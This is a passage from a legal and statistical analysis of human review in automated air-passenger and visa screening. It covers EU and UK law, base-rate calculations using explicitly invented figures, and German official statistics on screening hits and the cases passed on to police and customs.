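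Formal authority to overrule a program isn't enough either. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that a monitoring program has blamed the wrong employee, but she can't overrule it because nobody has shown her how to correct the record. Fear of punishment has a similar effect, and so does a screen that offers only "yes" and "no" where an official could previously find another solution.

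The authority also suggests ways to check the human review. An office can count how often reviewers reject results, as a starting point for further questions. It can insert deliberately wrong results to see which reviewers notice. It can also include people the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious.

In August 2025 the authority applied the finished guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which was using more than 100 selection tools and reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the authority told the administration to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. It defined this to mean that a person's assessment, not the computer's, must determine the consequences. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents an official from making that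 assessment, the decision may still be solely automated.

Under section 50A of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which applies to law enforcement, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted the section, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). A parallel provision covers other public bodies and companies.

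The British rules are looser about what happens when human involvement fails the test. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the ICO, the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Police may withhold the safeguards, for instance to protect an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A traveller could therefore miss a flight before anyone has looked at the case.

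The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026 with *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Two months later, it acknowledged in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists several migration uses as high-risk, including systems that assess the security, irregular migration or health risk posed by someone who intends to enter a member state, and systems that help officials examine visa and asylum applications.

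Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system's maker to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to examine each result, so both could be satisfied while the authority still falls short of the PNR Directive.

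One part of Article 14 does concern individual results. It requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exception covers the authorities most likely to stop someone because of a false match.

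None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Border databases may have longer, because the original Act's transition rules give AI components of the EU's large migration systems, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

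Some traveller checks may fall outside these articles. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and a program that checks bookings against a fixed list of features looks much like that. Because the CJEU has banned self-learning systems in passenger screening, the programs left to screening units may be too simple for the AI Act to cover. Their reviewers' duties would then come entirely from the other laws.

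### What judging an individual adds

One reason the law requires a person rather than a better program is accuracy, though whether human review is more accurate is a question for evidence. Another reason is justice, which would still apply if people and programs made equally many mistakes.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A program with fixed criteria puts Reis in a class of travellers who book late, pay cash and leave quickly. An exception for rebooked tickets would put him in a smaller class, but the program would still assess him by what other people with those features had done.

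Reviewers generalise too. An official who clears Reis relies on her general knowledge that airlines cancel flights and that agencies record payments oddly, so individual judgment can't be free of all generalisation. But she can also recognise a relevant fact that nobody listed in advance, and ask whether the reason for the rule applies to this man. If late booking matters because couriers try to leave the authorities little time, that reason doesn't apply to a man who booked late because his flight was cancelled.

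Because reviewers can use their own judgement, two officials may reach different conclusions about two travellers making the same funeral trip, and neither traveller would find that fair. Written review criteria can narrow the difference, but they also make the reviewer's assessment a little more like the program's.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) finds no general justification for a right against the state to a human decision, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may have a better foundation. A calibrated program is one whose stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 people scored at 20% turn out to be involved. Travellers would gain from that, but calibration is a property of groups, and it doesn't give Reis a person to whom he can explain his cancelled flight.

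### Six cases

Suppose first that an official approves Reis's hit in four seconds. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, called this "quasi-automation", in which someone looks for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a human decided. Such an approval fails every version of the test. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a review is adequate, though, because an official can properly discard a database hit in four seconds if the birth dates are decades apart. Confirming a pattern takes longer, since she has to look for facts the pattern left out.

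An official who checks only identity does real work but may not address the right question. After a database hit, the main doubt may be whether the traveller is the wanted Daniel Novak, although the CJEU requires the unit to consider more than that. Nobody doubted who Reis was. If an official confirms only his name and passport number, the program's result still determines whether he is treated as suspicious, so under the Dutch definition the computer has determined the consequences. The Central Unit's check in ETIAS has the same limit, so if a National Unit treated that check as sufficient, no official at either stage would have assessed whether the traveller poses a risk.

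An official who reads the whole file after seeing the score meets the legal tests if she can change the result. No provision discussed here sets the order in which she must see them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens nevertheless warns that what people see first tends to anchor their later judgment, and suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm gives its answer. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this effect. A court could still doubt the official's independence if her office's figures looked wrong. For example, so many PNR hits are false positives that a unit that confirmed nine in ten would have trouble showing that its officials had read the files.

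Language models create a newer problem, because an official might read only a model's half-page summary of the booking, think about it carefully and confirm the hit. She has used her judgment, but only on information that another automated process selected. If the summary leaves out the cancelled flight, she won't take it into account, however careful she is. The guidelines require her to consider all the relevant data, so her review seems to fall short even if she could have opened the full record with one click.

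Officials should be allowed to use summaries. The Dutch authority recognises that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer, and an ETIAS applicant might send 40 pages of bank statements. A summary that cites the passages it relies on can help an official find the relevant pages. She should then read those pages herself. Before confirming a hit, she should also check the record itself for innocent explanations, because she can't tell from the summary what it left out.

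In another office, the reviewer reads everything and can confirm a hit alone, but she needs her superior's consent to clear a traveller. Together they have the authority to change the result, which may be enough if the superior reads the file and answers promptly. But the arrangement makes it easier to agree with the machine, especially at the end of a shift when the superior is in a meeting. If the hit goes forward by default whenever consent is late, the reviewer lacks the authority that the guidelines require. By contrast, the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification requires the extra step before someone acts against a person. An office worried about careless clearances could require a second opinion for both outcomes.

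In the last case, the program checks 300 passengers and flags two, and nobody reviews the other 298. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that these people have also been profiled, because software that marks 1% of applications as risky has given the other 99% a low-risk profile. For tax returns, the authority concluded that leaving someone out of the manual check has no legal effect. The same should hold for an airline passenger who is not stopped at the airport, and Article 11 is in any case aimed at decisions that harm or significantly affect people.

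Under ETIAS, by contrast, an applicant without a hit receives a permit automatically. The permit has a legal effect, and Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, so issuing it automatically requires a legal basis. The ETIAS Regulation provides that basis.

*Is that your final decision?* (2021), an article by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale on Article 22 and decisions made in several stages, shows that a process can have adequate human input overall and still be fully automated for some of the people in it, because the machine decides whose case reaches a human. Looking only at the final step misses that earlier selection. At the border, it determines which travellers have to explain a cash payment. If the criteria pick out one community's travel habits, its members will face more examinations, and officials will find more offences among them, even if every individual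 review is excellent.

In its letter to the tax administration, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends drawing a random sample alongside the algorithm's selections to check whether the algorithm overrepresents any group. For passengers, this would mean officials reading the bookings of people nobody suspects, which is itself an intrusion and would need its own legal basis.

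## What calculation shows about a second, human stage of screening

Individual review is a second test, which an official applies only to people the program has already flagged. Its effect depends on how rare the targets are and on four rates, two for the machine and two for the reviewer. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) found no information on how accurate the reviewers are, and they point out in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that member states need not report their false positives or false negatives. The worked example below therefore uses invented figures.

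### Two tests in a row

The machine's detection rate (d) is the share of targets it flags, and its false-positive rate (f) is the share of innocent travellers it flags. The reviewer's two rates are the share of true hits she confirms (c) and the share of false hits she wrongly confirms (w). If T targets and N innocent people travel, then:

- The machine produces T × d true hits and N × f false ones.
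- The share of hits that are true is Td / (Td + Nf).
- The share of matches that are true is Tdc / (Tdc + Nfw).

Suppose ten million people fly in a year and 100 of them are real targets. The machine detects 80% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which gives 80 true hits and about 10,000 false ones. One reviewer examines every hit and correctly judges 90% of the true hits and 90% of the false ones. Another is just as accurate but short of time, so he accepts half the hits unread and examines the rest.

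| Group | Real targets | Innocent travellers | Share who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Hits | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Matches if the reviewer examines every hit | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Matches if the reviewer accepts half unread | 76 | 5,500 | 1.4% |

The ratio of a stage's two rates, d/f or c/w, is the factor by which that stage reduces the number of innocent people per target. Before screening, about 100,000 innocent people travel for each target. The machine is 800 times as likely to flag a target as an innocent person, which cuts that number to 125. The careful reviewer is nine times as likely to confirm a true hit as a false one, which cuts it to about 14. The hurried reviewer confirms 95% of true hits and 55% of false ones, a ratio of 1.7, which cuts it from 125 to 72. An official who confirms every hit has a ratio of one, so the number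 stays at 125.

The hurried reviewer passes on four more targets, which a police force might count in his favour. He also passes on 4,500 more innocent people, or over 1,100 for each extra target.

The official who confirms 55% of hits would also appear to get better results than his careful colleague, who confirms 11%. Anyone who took confirmed hits for correct ones would think the program far more accurate in his office, although both officials use the same one. The CJEU's figure of five false positives in every six people flagged has the same weakness, because it counts what reviewers decided. Overall accuracy is no better as a measure, because an official who rejected every hit would be right in 99.2% of cases without finding anyone.

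The law sets no percentage for reasonable suspicion, but the one-in-126 chance in this example seems a very weak basis for suspecting someone of serious crime on a hit alone.

### The argument from the base rate

The base rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a hit by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the target is. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, gives the example of a city of a million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a system that misclassifies 1% of each group. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 others. The chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is therefore just under 1%, not the 99% that someone committing the fallacy would assume.

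Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is the best-known critic of PNR screening on this ground. In *Passenger Name Records, data mining & data protection*, a report for the Council of Europe, Korff (2015) compares PNR screening with breast cancer screening. Testing all women over 50 works because the disease is common enough among them, but testing everyone over 15 would overwhelm hospitals with false positives. He concludes that authorities should never use profiles to look for anything as rare as a terrorist. In *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, Korff (2024) calls the fallacy "a lethal defect" that the Court failed to address. Thönnes and Vavoula write on Verfassungsblog that the point had come up at the oral hearing.

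Korff and epicenter.works slightly overstate the case when they both say that no improvement in the program can avoid the problem. In the worked example, half the hits would be correct if the false-positive rate fell to 0.0008%, or 80 wrong flags among ten million travellers. A pattern of booking habits is very unlikely to be that selective, but a comparison of passport numbers might be.

The result also depends on what the authorities are looking for. Smugglers, for example, are presumably more common than terrorists. With 1,000 targets among the ten million and the same four rates, 7% of hits and 42% of matches would be true. A unit can raise the base rate further by applying a pattern only on a route that many couriers use, much as doctors screen only older women. Korff replies that, at least for terrorism, even much smaller groups contain too few targets to make the exercise worthwhile.

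His medical comparison allows another answer. After an abnormal mammogram, a doctor orders more images or takes a tissue sample before diagnosing cancer. The Advocate General in the passenger case gave individual review a similar role. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, he knew about the many false matches but thought safeguards, including manual review, could deal with them.

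In principle, a reviewer could ensure that half the confirmed matches in the example were true, but only by wrongly confirming no more than 72 of the 10,000 false hits while still confirming 72 of the 80 true ones. A tissue sample can be that decisive because it supplies new evidence, which a second look at a booking may not do.

### How many hours it takes

At ten minutes a file, examining all 10,080 hits takes 1,680 hours, or roughly one official's working year. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 false positives a year across the EU if the system is 99.9% accurate. Examining those at the same rate would take about 83,000 hours a year, the work of about 50 officials.

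The hours alone therefore don't rule out a proper review, at least with a false-positive rate this low. Thönnes and Vavoula's doubts about reviewing so many false results are more convincing as a concern about attention. A reviewer in the example would read for an average of 21 hours between real targets, and she might never learn which files were the real ones.

With a higher false-positive rate, the hours do become a problem. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finns, showing each of them between one and 30 false alarms among 200 passengers and asking whether they would prioritise catching criminals or the privacy of innocent people. From the answers, they estimated that the public would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers, or 13%. They calculated that this rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU. At ten minutes each, the checks would occupy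 about 2,900 officials every day of the year.

The survey does not establish consent to such a system. The passengers in the survey included up to four criminals per 200, a far higher base rate than one in 100,000. The number of criminals shown did not measurably change the answers, so respondents may have expressed a general preference for security without weighing the two numbers against each other.

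### Targets that review misses

The two stages together detect d × c of the targets, which can never be more than d. In the example, the machine misses 20 of the 100 targets and the careful reviewer wrongly dismisses eight of the 80 targets it flags, so 28 get through.

To catch more of the 20, officials would have to loosen the criteria, which would send more innocent people to the reviewer. Suppose looser criteria raise the detection rate to 95% and triple the false-positive rate. After review, the unit passes on about 14 more targets and 2,000 more innocent travellers, and the work takes 5,000 hours.

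The unit also cannot tell from its own records how many targets it is missing. Wernick and colleagues note that false negatives can only be established in a controlled evaluation, where the testers already know who the targets are. Reading a random sample of unselected cases, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests, would not help much. With 20 targets among almost ten million unflagged passengers, only about one in 50 samples of 10,000 people would contain a target.

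Giving the reviewer more time can cause her to miss more targets. The longer she reads, the more innocent explanations she is likely to find, and she may find some for a courier's booking too, particularly if the courier arranged it to look ordinary. Suppose that longer reading halves the share of innocent people she wrongly confirms, from 10% to 5%, but cuts the share of targets she correctly confirms from 90% to 60%. She then passes on 48 targets and 500 innocent people. Targets rise from 6.7% to 8.8% of the people she passes on, so her work looks more accurate, but she has missed 24 more of them. She would have little reason to notice, since dismissing a file is nearly always right. Experiments are needed to show how much the rarity of targets affects real reviewers.

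Longer reviews also mean that the same staff can review fewer files. At half an hour per file, 1,680 hours cover only a third of the hits. If the unit drops the rest, it loses about 53 of the 80 detected targets unreviewed. If it approves the rest, some 6,700 people go forward without a review.

### When the reviewer sees what the machine saw

The formulas work only if c and w describe how the reviewer performs on hits. An office that tested its officials on ordinary bookings could greatly overestimate how well they review hits.

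Suppose an official finds one in ten ordinary bookings suspicious, mostly because of late purchases and cash payments. The program flags travellers for those same features, so she might find six in ten of its false hits suspicious. She would then confirm 6,000 innocent travellers along with the 72 targets, and only 1.2% of the confirmed matches would be true. Her errors and the program's are dependent because the same features mislead both. If she only reapplied the program's pattern, she would confirm every hit.

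Mistakes in the data have a similar effect. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (Haitsma, 2023) describes booking data with missing entries and with fictitious names and passport numbers entered when a flight changed at the last minute. Passengers supply much of this information themselves. If an agency enters a card payment as cash, the program and the reviewer will both read "cash".

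A reviewer can still benefit from reading the same booking record. The pattern that flagged Paulo Reis used three features, and his reviewer cleared him with a fourth, the change history, which the program had not used. Evidence from outside the record would be better still, because it would not repeat the airline's mistakes.

### Why names are easier than patterns

A reviewer is much more likely to find such evidence when the doubt is about identity. One example is the student who shares the name Daniel Novak with a wanted man. If birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, a stranger with the same name would share the wanted man's date of birth about once in 22,000 cases, while the wanted man would match every time. Comparing birth dates therefore has a ratio of about 22,000, against nine for the careful reviewer of patterns. In practice, birth dates cluster and clerks mistype them, so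 the ratio is lower, but it should still be enough to settle most cases.

Korff also objects to basic identity checks and profiling on different grounds. In 2015 he found that passport-type data was enough to identify people already wanted by the authorities. In *Opinion on the Passenger Name Record CJEU case*, Korff (2021) therefore considers full booking data disproportionate for basic identity checks, but he calls the more complex criteria and profiles "inherently and irredeemably flawed".

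The file behind a pattern hit may contain no fact that shows whether the traveller is a real target. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 false hits contain an innocent explanation, as Reis's booking did, and that none of the 80 true hits does. A reviewer who makes no mistakes clears those 3,000. She is left with 7,080 files, of which 1.1% concern real targets, and she cannot tell which. She can confirm them all, which sends 7,000 innocent people to the police or customs, or drop them all and miss every target.

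Under the Court's rule on reasonable suspicion, the unit should probably drop pattern hits unless it has other information. A reviewer who judges 90% of pattern hits correctly must therefore have access to incriminating facts beyond the pattern, because reading the booking carefully would not be enough.

### Whether one file can reveal discrimination

The Court also expects individual review to exclude discriminatory results, though indirect discrimination is a property of many results together.

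Suppose one million of the ten million passengers belong to a community whose members often buy tickets with cash from local agencies, and that they account for 4,000 of the 10,000 false hits. The program then wrongly flags 0.4% of the community and less than 0.07% of everyone else, so an innocent member of the community is six times as likely to be flagged as another innocent passenger. The careful reviewer treats all files alike and wrongly confirms 10% of the false hits in each group, which leaves 400 innocent people from the community and 600 others. Review cuts the total from 10,000 to 1,000, but innocent members of the community are still six times as likely to be among those wrongly confirmed.

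All 4,000 files may look correct. The reviewer might notice that many of the names seem to come from one community, but to see that the community is overrepresented, she would also need to know that it makes up only a tenth of all passengers. The files can't show her this because they cover only flagged passengers.

Haitsma likewise argues that it often takes statistical analysis to show which data leads to indirect discrimination. A name, an address or a travel date near a religious holiday can stand in for ethnicity or religion, but the data would be useless for screening without such details. He thinks customs officers, who must ensure that the review was lawful, can at most check that the unit followed its own procedures. In *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023), Gerards adds that discrimination by proxy is hard to find when nobody knows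 which combination of factors an algorithm treats as a pattern. Written criteria should reduce that difficulty.

Reviewers can introduce a bias of their own. Thönnes and Vavoula warn of selective adherence, the tendency to accept a machine's result more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. If reviewers in the example wrongly confirmed 20% of false hits from the community and 10% of the others, its members would be 12 times as likely as other travellers to be sent forward without cause. Reviewers might still give a plausible reason for each decision. Thönnes and Vavoula add that such a bias is harder to detect if the police who receive the match share it.

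One good reply to the argument that a reviewer can't see discrimination is that some forbidden criteria are visible in a single file. A booking can include a request for a kosher or halal meal, and if a hit lists that request among its reasons, the reviewer can see without statistics that the program has used religion. She can stop the hit and report the criterion. But this works only if the program shows its reasons, and only for proxies that an official would recognise, which rules out one such as a cash payment.

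The other reply is that the office can give its reviewers the totals. An analyst could compare each criterion's hits across groups every month and tell reviewers when one group's share is unusually high. Reviewers would then have the "reason to believe" that the Court requires before a unit must withhold a result as discriminatory. Because the base rate is low, over 99% of hits in the example are false, so the share of each group that the program flags is almost the same as that group's false-positive rate. The analyst therefore doesn't need to find out who was guilty to make the comparison.

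The group figures are harder to obtain. The PNR Directive prohibits units from processing booking data in a way that reveals ethnic origin or religion, so the analyst may have to use nationality as a rough substitute, which would miss minorities who are citizens. A supervisory authority could commission a separate study if the law allowed it to collect the missing data. A difference between groups would not prove unlawful discrimination, because it may have an objective justification, but the unit would have to look for one.

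The second reply is stronger because it also covers neutral-looking criteria and the reviewers' own decisions. It shifts much of the work from the reviewer to the office. Korff found in 2024 that neither the member states nor the Commission had tried to assess whether PNR screening produces discriminatory results, and he argues that the Court should have demanded the data.

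## Figures and inspections from offices that screen travellers

Germany comes closest to providing real figures to replace the invented ones. Its government regularly publishes how many hits the program produces, how many cases reviewers pass on and how many arrests follow. Readers can learn a fair amount about the reviewers' work by comparing these numbers, although none of them is an error rate.

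### Six years of German figures

Opposition members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, repeatedly ask about the country's passenger information unit, and the federal government (Bundesregierung) has to answer in writing. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from its August 2022 answer, *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*. *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* covers 2023, and the questioners' introduction to it gives totals for 2022. The two latest answers are *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), on 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), on 2025.

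| Year | Database hits | Pattern hits | Unit of counting | Cases passed on | Share passed on | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 235,889 | 1,811 | Single hits | 24,561 | 10% | 460 |
| 2021 | 304,135 | 5,561 | Single hits | 46,958 | 15% | 1,052 |
| 2022 | 441,608 | Not given | Single hits | 87,845 | 20% | Not given |
| 2023 | 377,363 | 6,415 | Single hits | 68,856 | 18% | 1,484 |
| 2024 | 207,409 | 6,831 | Cases | 89,982 | 42% | 1,525 |
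| 2025 | 242,427 | 4,615 | Cases | 100,406 | 41% | 1,556 |

"Patterns" is the German name for pre-determined criteria. A case is a file in which the unit groups all the hits on one passenger and one flight.

### Why the share passed on rose from 10% to 42%

The recorded share of hits that German reviewers confirmed was four times as high in 2024 as in 2020, probably mostly because the government changed how it counts. More careless reviewing or a much better program could also raise the share.

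Until 2023 the government reported the number of individual hits alongside the number of cases passed on to the police or customs. One passenger can cause several hits, because airlines send the same booking more than once. In 2023 the unit received 454 million records on 126 million passengers, or 3.6 per passenger. If Daniel Novak caused three hits and the reviewer confirmed that he was the wanted man, the statistics recorded three hits but only one case passed on. For 2024 the government said it had grouped such hits into cases before counting them, so Novak would appear once in each figure.

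If reviewers had also passed on 42% of cases in 2023, the 68,856 cases they passed on would have come from a total of about 164,000, averaging 2.3 hits each. That average is plausible, since airlines send each passenger's data three or four times. The change of unit could therefore explain the whole jump between 2023 and 2024. Figures for a single year counted both ways would settle the question, but the government hasn't published any.

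It can't account for the rise from 10% to 18% between 2020 and 2023, when the unit of counting stayed the same. Dividing by the number of passengers helps here. (The passenger totals count frequent flyers once for every trip.)

| Period | Hits or cases per million passengers | Cases passed on per million passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,700 hits | 790 |
| 2021 | 4,900 hits | 750 |
| First half of 2022 | 4,000 hits | 740 |
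| 2023 | 3,100 hits | 550 |
| 2024 | 1,400 cases | 590 |
| 2025 | 1,400 cases | 570 |

Between 2020 and early 2022, the number of hits per million passengers almost halved, while the number of cases passed on per million fell only slightly, so reviewers passed on a larger share of hits. The more likely explanation is that the program produced fewer false hits, either because the matching improved or because airlines sent better data. If reviewers had just begun to approve more hits, the number of cases passed on per million should have risen. This is an inference, because the mix of airlines and routes also changed a great deal in those years.

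The drop from 740 to 550 cases per million coincides with the Court of Justice's passenger data judgment of June 2022. According to the Bundesregierung, the unit began applying the required link between the offence and air travel on 1 February 2023, and two weeks later it stopped screening flights inside the EU unless there was a specific threat assessment. It also trained its reviewers to meet the stricter requirements for individual review.

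The kinds of alert that led to action changed too. In 2021, 57% of the measures that officers carried out on wanted people served only to establish the whereabouts of someone who might be a witness rather than a suspect. By 2023 that share had fallen to 26%. Reviewers may have become stricter and started to drop alerts unconnected with serious crime, but this can explain only part of the fall, because the share was already down to 43% in the first half of 2022, and almost all of that period came before the judgment.

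### The conflicting early totals

Official sources give two different sets of figures for 2020. The interior ministry first reported 78,179 hits, of which reviewers confirmed 5,347. The August 2022 answer gives about 237,700 hits and 24,561 cases passed on.

Both totals are probably correct. The lower one seems to cover only alerts on people, while the higher one also includes alerts on objects, in practice passports and other documents. Subtracting 5,347 from 24,561 leaves 19,214 cases, or 78% of those passed on. Object alerts also made up 78% in 2023, when the government reported them separately. Duplicate hits may explain some of the remaining difference. Dividing 24,561 by 78,179 gives 31%, but this mixes the two sets and is not the confirmation rate for any group of hits.

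The most quoted figure dates from April 2019. In about eight months, the system had produced 94,098 hits, of which 277 (0.3%) were useful. Some accounts describe the 277 as passengers against whom the authorities ordered measures. If so, reviewers may have confirmed many more hits.

The 277 hits seem to be all those that reviewers had confirmed by April, and "measures ordered" seems to mean that the unit had passed them on. In the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll* (2019), the questioners describe the 277 as the hits left after manual review, which the unit then handed to the Federal Police. The government uses the same description in its reply and explains why so few remained. Three months later, the Bundesregierung's *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt* gave a separate count of 514 confirmed hits for which officers had found the passenger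 at the airport and carried out what the alert asked for. They had arrested 57 people.

The share was low because data was missing. The program compared first name, surname and date of birth with the alerts, but the Bundesregierung said that most airlines neither collected nor sent dates of birth. An alert for a fraudster called Daniel Novak, born in 1961, could therefore match a student with the same name. Reviewers compared everything in the booking with the alert, and in 99.7% of cases they didn't find enough to confirm the hit.

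That could be the result of careful review, or reviewers could have dropped nearly every hit without a date of birth because nothing in the file could settle whether the match was correct. In that case, some of the 93,821 discarded hits may have concerned people who really were wanted. Under the Court's test, a reviewer who has no evidence either way should let the passenger go. But the reviewer then discards the hit for lack of information, and it would be wrong to count that as finding an error.

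The unit did not begin permanent document matching until 4 June 2019. A passport number is much easier to verify than a common name, so this change alone would have raised the share of hits that reviewers confirmed.

### What became of the confirmed cases

Object alerts still made up about three-quarters of the cases that the unit passed on in 2025 (76,204 of 100,406). The government has no analysis of what officers did about them, so nobody has published any outcome for that share of the reviewers' positive decisions.

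A correct document hit can concern a harmless person. Suppose a tourist reports her passport lost, finds it in a coat pocket a week later and flies to Frankfurt with it. The number on the alert matches the one in her booking, so a reviewer who checks only the number will confirm the hit. Under the Court's judgment, the reviewer should also check whether anything suggests terrorism or serious crime. The published total doesn't distinguish this tourist from a smuggler travelling on a stolen passport.

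The remaining 24,202 cases concern wanted people and perhaps some pattern hits. The Bundesregierung lists 12,819 measures in which officers met the passenger and established that he or she was the person in the alert:

- 5,408 targeted open checks
- 2,848 inquiries into someone's whereabouts
- 2,549 covert checks or observations
- 1,556 arrests
- 458 refusals of entry

Reviewers therefore had the right person in at least roughly half of these cases. The other 11,383 are unexplained. As the questioners point out, some passengers will have booked and then not flown. Officers may have missed others in the terminal. Some cases may have come from patterns rather than alerts, and in others the reviewer may have confirmed a match to the wrong person. These possibilities have very different implications for the quality of review, but the statistics do not distinguish between them.

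In 2021, officers met 9,761 passengers in connection with alerts on people, but the measures listed against passengers who were the wanted person total only 8,844. If the other 917 were cases of mistaken identity, about 9% of the people whom officers approached were the wrong ones. The Bundesregierung doesn't explain the difference, and officers may also have found the right person and taken no listed measure. The unit must know how many were cases of mistaken identity, and that would be the most useful single number it could publish about its reviewers.

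Arrest counts are a poor substitute for data on whether reviewers were right. heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the 2024 figures, calls the success rate low because 548 million records led to 1,525 arrests. Each passenger has several records, so dividing by records makes the system look worse than it is, although the rate is still only about one arrest per 100,000 passengers. More importantly, most alerts don't call for an arrest. An officer who discreetly notes that a man under observation has landed with two companions has done what the alert required, and the reviewer was right to send the case.

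Arrests also don't show what the screening ultimately achieved. The German federal government said in 2019 that it kept no systematic record of whether the measures later helped to prevent or prosecute a crime, so a reviewer who forwarded a weak case would have no such record showing that it hadn't helped.

### Very little is known about pattern hits

Pattern hits, which are harder to review than alerts on named people, made up less than 2% of cases in 2025. The government doesn't separately report how many of these hits reviewers confirmed.

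The totals may not include pattern hits. The answers for 2020 to 2023 describe the cases passed on as searches for people and documents, which suggests that the totals for those years exclude pattern hits. The later answers omit that description. If reviewers had confirmed all 4,615 pattern cases in 2025, or none of them, the overall share passed on would have changed by less than two percentage points.

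Police and customs request the patterns in writing, based on how known offenders have travelled. The unit sometimes uses stored booking data to make a pattern more specific, so that fewer people fit it, and involves its data protection officer when it does. It must check each pattern at least every six months.

In May 2024 the unit had 56 active patterns: 43 for the Federal Police, 12 for customs and one for the Federal Criminal Police Office. By October 2025 it had 83. The oldest had been running for 1,393 days, or nearly four years, so it should have been through at least seven checks. The government doesn't mention the results of those checks, or whether reviewers' dismissals affected them.

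The number of patterns grew, but they produced about a third fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024. The 4,615 cases were one passenger in 38,000, or 0.0026%. Even if all of them were false, the false-positive rate would be far below the 0.1% in the invented example. In that example, about half the hits would have been correct if the false-positive rate had been 0.0008%. The German patterns may therefore be selective enough to give a reviewer a reasonable chance of finding a real courier.

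The patterns may equally be narrow and wrong. A pattern that flags only 50 people a year can still flag the wrong 50, and nobody outside the unit can tell without knowing how many of those flags were confirmed and how many couriers fit no pattern. The rate is also calculated over all passengers, including those on routes to which no pattern applies, so it must be higher on the routes the patterns target.

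### Enough staff to look, at least on paper

In each of these answers from 2022 on, the government states that the unit reviews all incoming hits. In August 2022 it reported that the unit had filled only about 74 of its 130 posts. The shortage was worst in the middle grade of the civil service, where 19 of 45 posts were filled.

A rough calculation suggests that the claim is credible. If 74 officials had each worked 1,680 hours a year and done nothing but review the 309,696 hits of 2021, they would have had 24 minutes per hit. In the first half of 2022, as air travel recovered, they would have had 18 minutes. With 100 officials and 247,042 cases, the figure for 2025 is about 41 minutes per case, but a case can contain several hits, so this doesn't prove that reviewers had more time for each hit.

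These figures are all upper limits, because the posts include managers and the people who build patterns, and the unit must also search its stored data when other authorities ask. Such requests rose from 4,194 in 2021 to 7,120 in 2025. Hits also arrive unevenly. A reviewer may have an hour to spare on a quiet morning and then receive 30 hits from three aircraft that are about to land.

In mid-2024 the unit had filled 95 of 132 posts. By October 2025 it had filled all 93 of its posts, but only because the government listed 39 fewer; the number of officials had fallen by two. By June 2026 the government listed 100 posts, all filled.

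So the German unit probably had time to open every file, but that doesn't show whether its officials used the time to look for innocent explanations.

### Five in six, and what such counts leave out

The Court's EU-wide figure that at least five in every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives (paragraph 106) comes from the Commission's 2020 review of the PNR Directive.

For that review, the European Commission gathered information from several sources, including regular meetings with the travel industry and the national authorities that apply the directive. Its staff paper warned that the statistics from member states were "not fully standardised" and unsuitable for hard quantitative analysis, a passage that the German questioners quoted in 2022. In Germany, the share of discarded results fell from 82% to 58% when the government began to count cases. A European average that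 combined hits from some countries with cases or passengers from others could be wrong by a similar margin.

The Court's general conclusion still holds. German reviewers confirmed only 1,960 of 111,588 hits in 2019, under 2%, and even under the newer counting method they discard more than half of all cases. But five in six is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark. A unit that discards 60% of its cases isn't necessarily less careful than the 2018–2019 average, and one that discards 90% may have worse data.

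All these figures are also limited to reviewers' decisions, so they can't show whether any rejections or confirmations were wrong, or whether the program failed to flag wanted people.

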